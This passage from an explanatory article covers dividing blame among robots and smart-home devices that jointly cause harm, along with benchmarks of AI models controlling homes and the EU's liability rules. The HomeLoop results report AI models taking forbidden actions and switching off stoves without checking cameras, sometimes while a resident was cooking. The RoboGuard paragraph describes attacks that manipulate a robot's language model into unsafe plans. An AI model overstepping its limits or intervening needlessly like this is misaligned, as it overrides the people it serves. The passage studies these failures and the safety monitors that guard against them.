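The third step uses two formulas. Let P be the joint penalty, M the highest penalty possible, and Pᵢ the lowest penalty that robot i could have achieved by changing only what it controls, such as the size of its load. Then

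bᵢ = ½·(M + P − Pᵢ)

blame of robot i = P·bᵢ / (b₁ + b₂ + …)

The original adds a tiny constant to each bᵢ to prevent division by zero.

Suppose robots A and B block a corridor and the penalty is 10, the maximum. The penalty would have been 2 if A had carried a small shelf, or 6 if B had. Then b is ½·(10 + 8) = 9 for A and ½·(10 + 4) = 7 for B. Dividing the penalty in the ratio 9 to 7 gives 5.6 to A and 4.4 to B.

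If B could have changed nothing, its b would be 5 and it would still receive a blame of 3.6. This solves the puzzle of the four extractor fans, although it looks unfair. Suppose the penalty is 10 whenever the pressure drop exceeds 5 Pa and 0 otherwise. With four fans running, no fan can prevent the harm alone, so none is to blame under the but-for test. Under the formula, each fan has a b of 5 and a blame of 2.5. A fan receives some blame for taking part, and more if it could have prevented the harm alone.

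The blame applies only to situations that the original plans produced, so a robot that takes a new route may cause harm where no penalty has been calculated. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore train a model on the known cases to predict penalties for other situations. One version also learns from the imagined alternatives, such as A with a small shelf.

The simulations covered the warehouse corridor, a kitchen where food must stay away from the bins, and an underwater setting where the robots' chemical samples can damage coral. When half of the robots replanned, the method left less harm than the alternatives in all three settings. For 100 robots, the basic version took 4 minutes in the underwater setting, 12 minutes in the warehouse, and almost three and a half hours in the kitchen.

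They also drove two real robots through an indoor delivery course, using the version that learns from imagined alternatives.

| Method | Average rate of harmful states |
|---|---|
| Each robot ignores the harm | 40.3% |
| Difference reward | 38.9% |
| Considerate reward | 46.8% |
| Blame, extended to new situations | 10.3% |

The difference reward penalizes each robot only for how much the harm would have changed if that robot alone had acted differently. The considerate reward makes each robot weigh its task against the harm. The considerate reward did worse than no correction. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to the penalties being smaller with only two robots, which made each robot less careful. The course made some harm unavoidable, so 10% may be close to the best possible, but the test was small, with only two robots on one course.

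A larger limitation of the blame method is that the monitor must already have a description of the harm and its penalty. It cannot detect for itself that people need the corridor. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) offers a partial solution, in which a single robot learns how severe its side effects are by asking people, mainly in the situations where an answer would be most informative. For harm that robots cause jointly, people would have to judge combinations, and there are far more of those. The blame method also assumes that no robot's actions affect another's task, so it does not cover devices that trigger one another.

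Later work divides responsibility in other ways. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that adds the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the harm each one adds. If two small shelves would have caused no penalty, A's large shelf adds 6 when it comes first and 8 when it comes second, so A's share is 7 and B's is 3. This is arguably fairer than a split of 5.6 and 4.4, but it requires the penalty for every combination of robots, and there are about 34 million combinations for 25 robots. *CARGO* (2026), which covers cooperative driving, holds a car responsible for the risk that a safer action would have avoided. It separately rewards a car for helping others to act well.

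Finding the responsible agent is much harder when investigators have no model of the harm, only records of what happened. *AUDITA* (2026) reports that on Who&When, a benchmark for tracing failures in teams of AI agents, the best methods that use a language model as judge identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. AUDITA's own method first discards every command whose effects never reached the outcome, then works out what would have happened otherwise.

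### One AI model in charge of everything

Another approach is to give a single AI model control of all the devices. Every command would pass through it, so two rules could no longer conflict unnoticed. In *Worse Together*, a single coordinator usually did better than a team. But the model would have to time its actions, predict their side effects and respond to hazards as they develop.

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 11 models handle requests in a simulated home, including requests that depend on timing. The home's devices gradually change its temperature, light, humidity and air quality, and half of the 600 requests are impossible to fulfil. GPT-4.1 did best, averaging 54%. It carried out 84% of the feasible direct commands, such as setting an air purifier to full speed, but only 34% of the feasible requests to coordinate two machines, such as making the dishwasher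 and the washing machine finish together. It also recognised only 12% to 34% of the impossible scheduling requests. Current models would probably do better than these 2025 ones.

*IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), tests for side effects in 161 household tasks with 388 risks, many of which appear only once the model has begun to act. For instance, a robot may take a plate from a cupboard and find that it is dirty. The benchmark checks safety at each risky step, because a robot that puts an apple on the plate and wipes the plate afterwards ends with a clean plate and a contaminated apple. The models completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely. ElMallah and colleagues report that GPT-4o finished 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. Telling the models to think about hazards first raised safety by 9.3% on average but lowered the share of tasks they finished by 9.4%.

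HomeLoop tests the newest models and includes hazards that develop over time. An AI model controls a robot, the house cameras and the networked devices in a simulated house. The same alarm can have different causes. For example, a smoke alarm may mean an overheating pan, a pan on fire, a resident cooking or a faulty sensor. ElMallah and colleagues ran six models twice on each of 20 tasks, for 40 runs per model. The last two columns count failed runs in which the model did something the task forbade or omitted a required intervention.

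| Model | Overall score | Hazard tasks | Forbidden action | Missed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.9% | 43% | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 51.4% | 57% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.2% | 64% | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.9% | 64% | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39.0% | 29% | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.0% | 29% | 12 | 2 |

The best model overall ranked only fourth on hazards. Astra, Gemini and Luna usually switched off the stove or water within a second of the alarm, and in 39 of 40 cases they did so before checking any camera. Astra did this in all eight runs where the alarm was harmless or false.

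By the threshold above, switching off a stove when a smoke alarm sounds is reasonable even if a fire is unlikely, because a spoilt meal is a minor harm. HomeLoop counts switching it off while somebody is cooking as a failure equal to missing a fire, though ElMallah and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences differ. Their reason is that the resident is present and the robot can look before it acts. There was time to look, since an overheating pan catches fire 170 seconds after the alarm and Sonnet, which always looked first, typically intervened after about 23 seconds. It intervened in all six runs with a real hazard but also in five of the eight without one, so looking first did not ensure that it drew the right conclusion.

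The simulation pauses while a model thinks, which favors slow models, but adding the delays back changed only one result. The choice of house mattered more, so a good result in one home is weak evidence about another. Gemma passed 42% of the tasks in ten other homes, compared with 60% of the same mix in the main house. It never took a forbidden action in the main tests, but it did in 15 runs in the other homes. In seven of eight homes, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

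Real homes also have failures that these benchmarks mostly leave out. For *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) had the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 write 50 tests for AI agents that manage homes through the Home Assistant platform, and checked each test by hand. The tests include devices that depend on one another, sensors that disagree and updates that have to be reversed. Agents that repeatedly acted, observed and reconsidered showed promise on such failures, but this approach helped little when they only had to control several devices.

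A single model thus removes conflicts between controllers, but it must still interpret readings correctly. Because every device depends on the same interpretation, one mistake about the cause of an alarm can affect the stove, the water and the door together. A separate monitor can limit the damage. RoboGuard, cited by ElMallah and colleagues, checks a robot's plans against safety rules before the robot acts. When attackers tried to manipulate the robot's language model into dangerous behaviour, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. Such a monitor suits rules that apply whatever the cause of a reading, such as a pressure limit, but it cannot determine whether a wet sensor means a leak.

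### Devices from different makers

A power grid has an operator that monitors the whole system and can ask for ride-through rules that bind everyone, but usually nobody has that role in a home with one company's lock, another's heater and a third's automation platform.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to consumer products since 13 December 2024, does require makers to look beyond their own products. Under Article 6, a safety assessment must consider a product's effect on other products, and their effect on it, where it is reasonably foreseeable that people will use them together. This expressly includes products that connect to one another. A maker of extractor fans should therefore consider gas water heaters, which many homes have.

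The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive sets the rules for who pays after an accident. It covers software as well as physical goods, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 7, a court assessing whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. If two makers are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the court must presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

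Both laws still assess one product at a time and consider only what is reasonably foreseeable. The maker of a fan can foresee a water heater more easily than two other fans and a newly sealed window. The directive also requires a defect, so if a court finds that each of the three fans is as safe as people are entitled to expect, the resident has no claim under it, even though together they filled the house with exhaust gas.

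Neither law makes anyone responsible for monitoring the devices in a particular home. The company that runs the automation platform is well placed to do it because many of the commands already pass through its servers, but it cannot see commands that another service sends straight to a device. A monitor inside the home can detect more of them, but using one is a lot to ask of an ordinary resident, who has to install it, choose its rules and decide which rule takes priority in a fire.

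*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when AI agents from different companies work together, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards, depending on how the companies keep their logs, and that some outcomes have no single point of failure to find. Anyone monitoring the combined system therefore needs access to every company's records before anything goes wrong, but each company currently decides what to record and who can see it.
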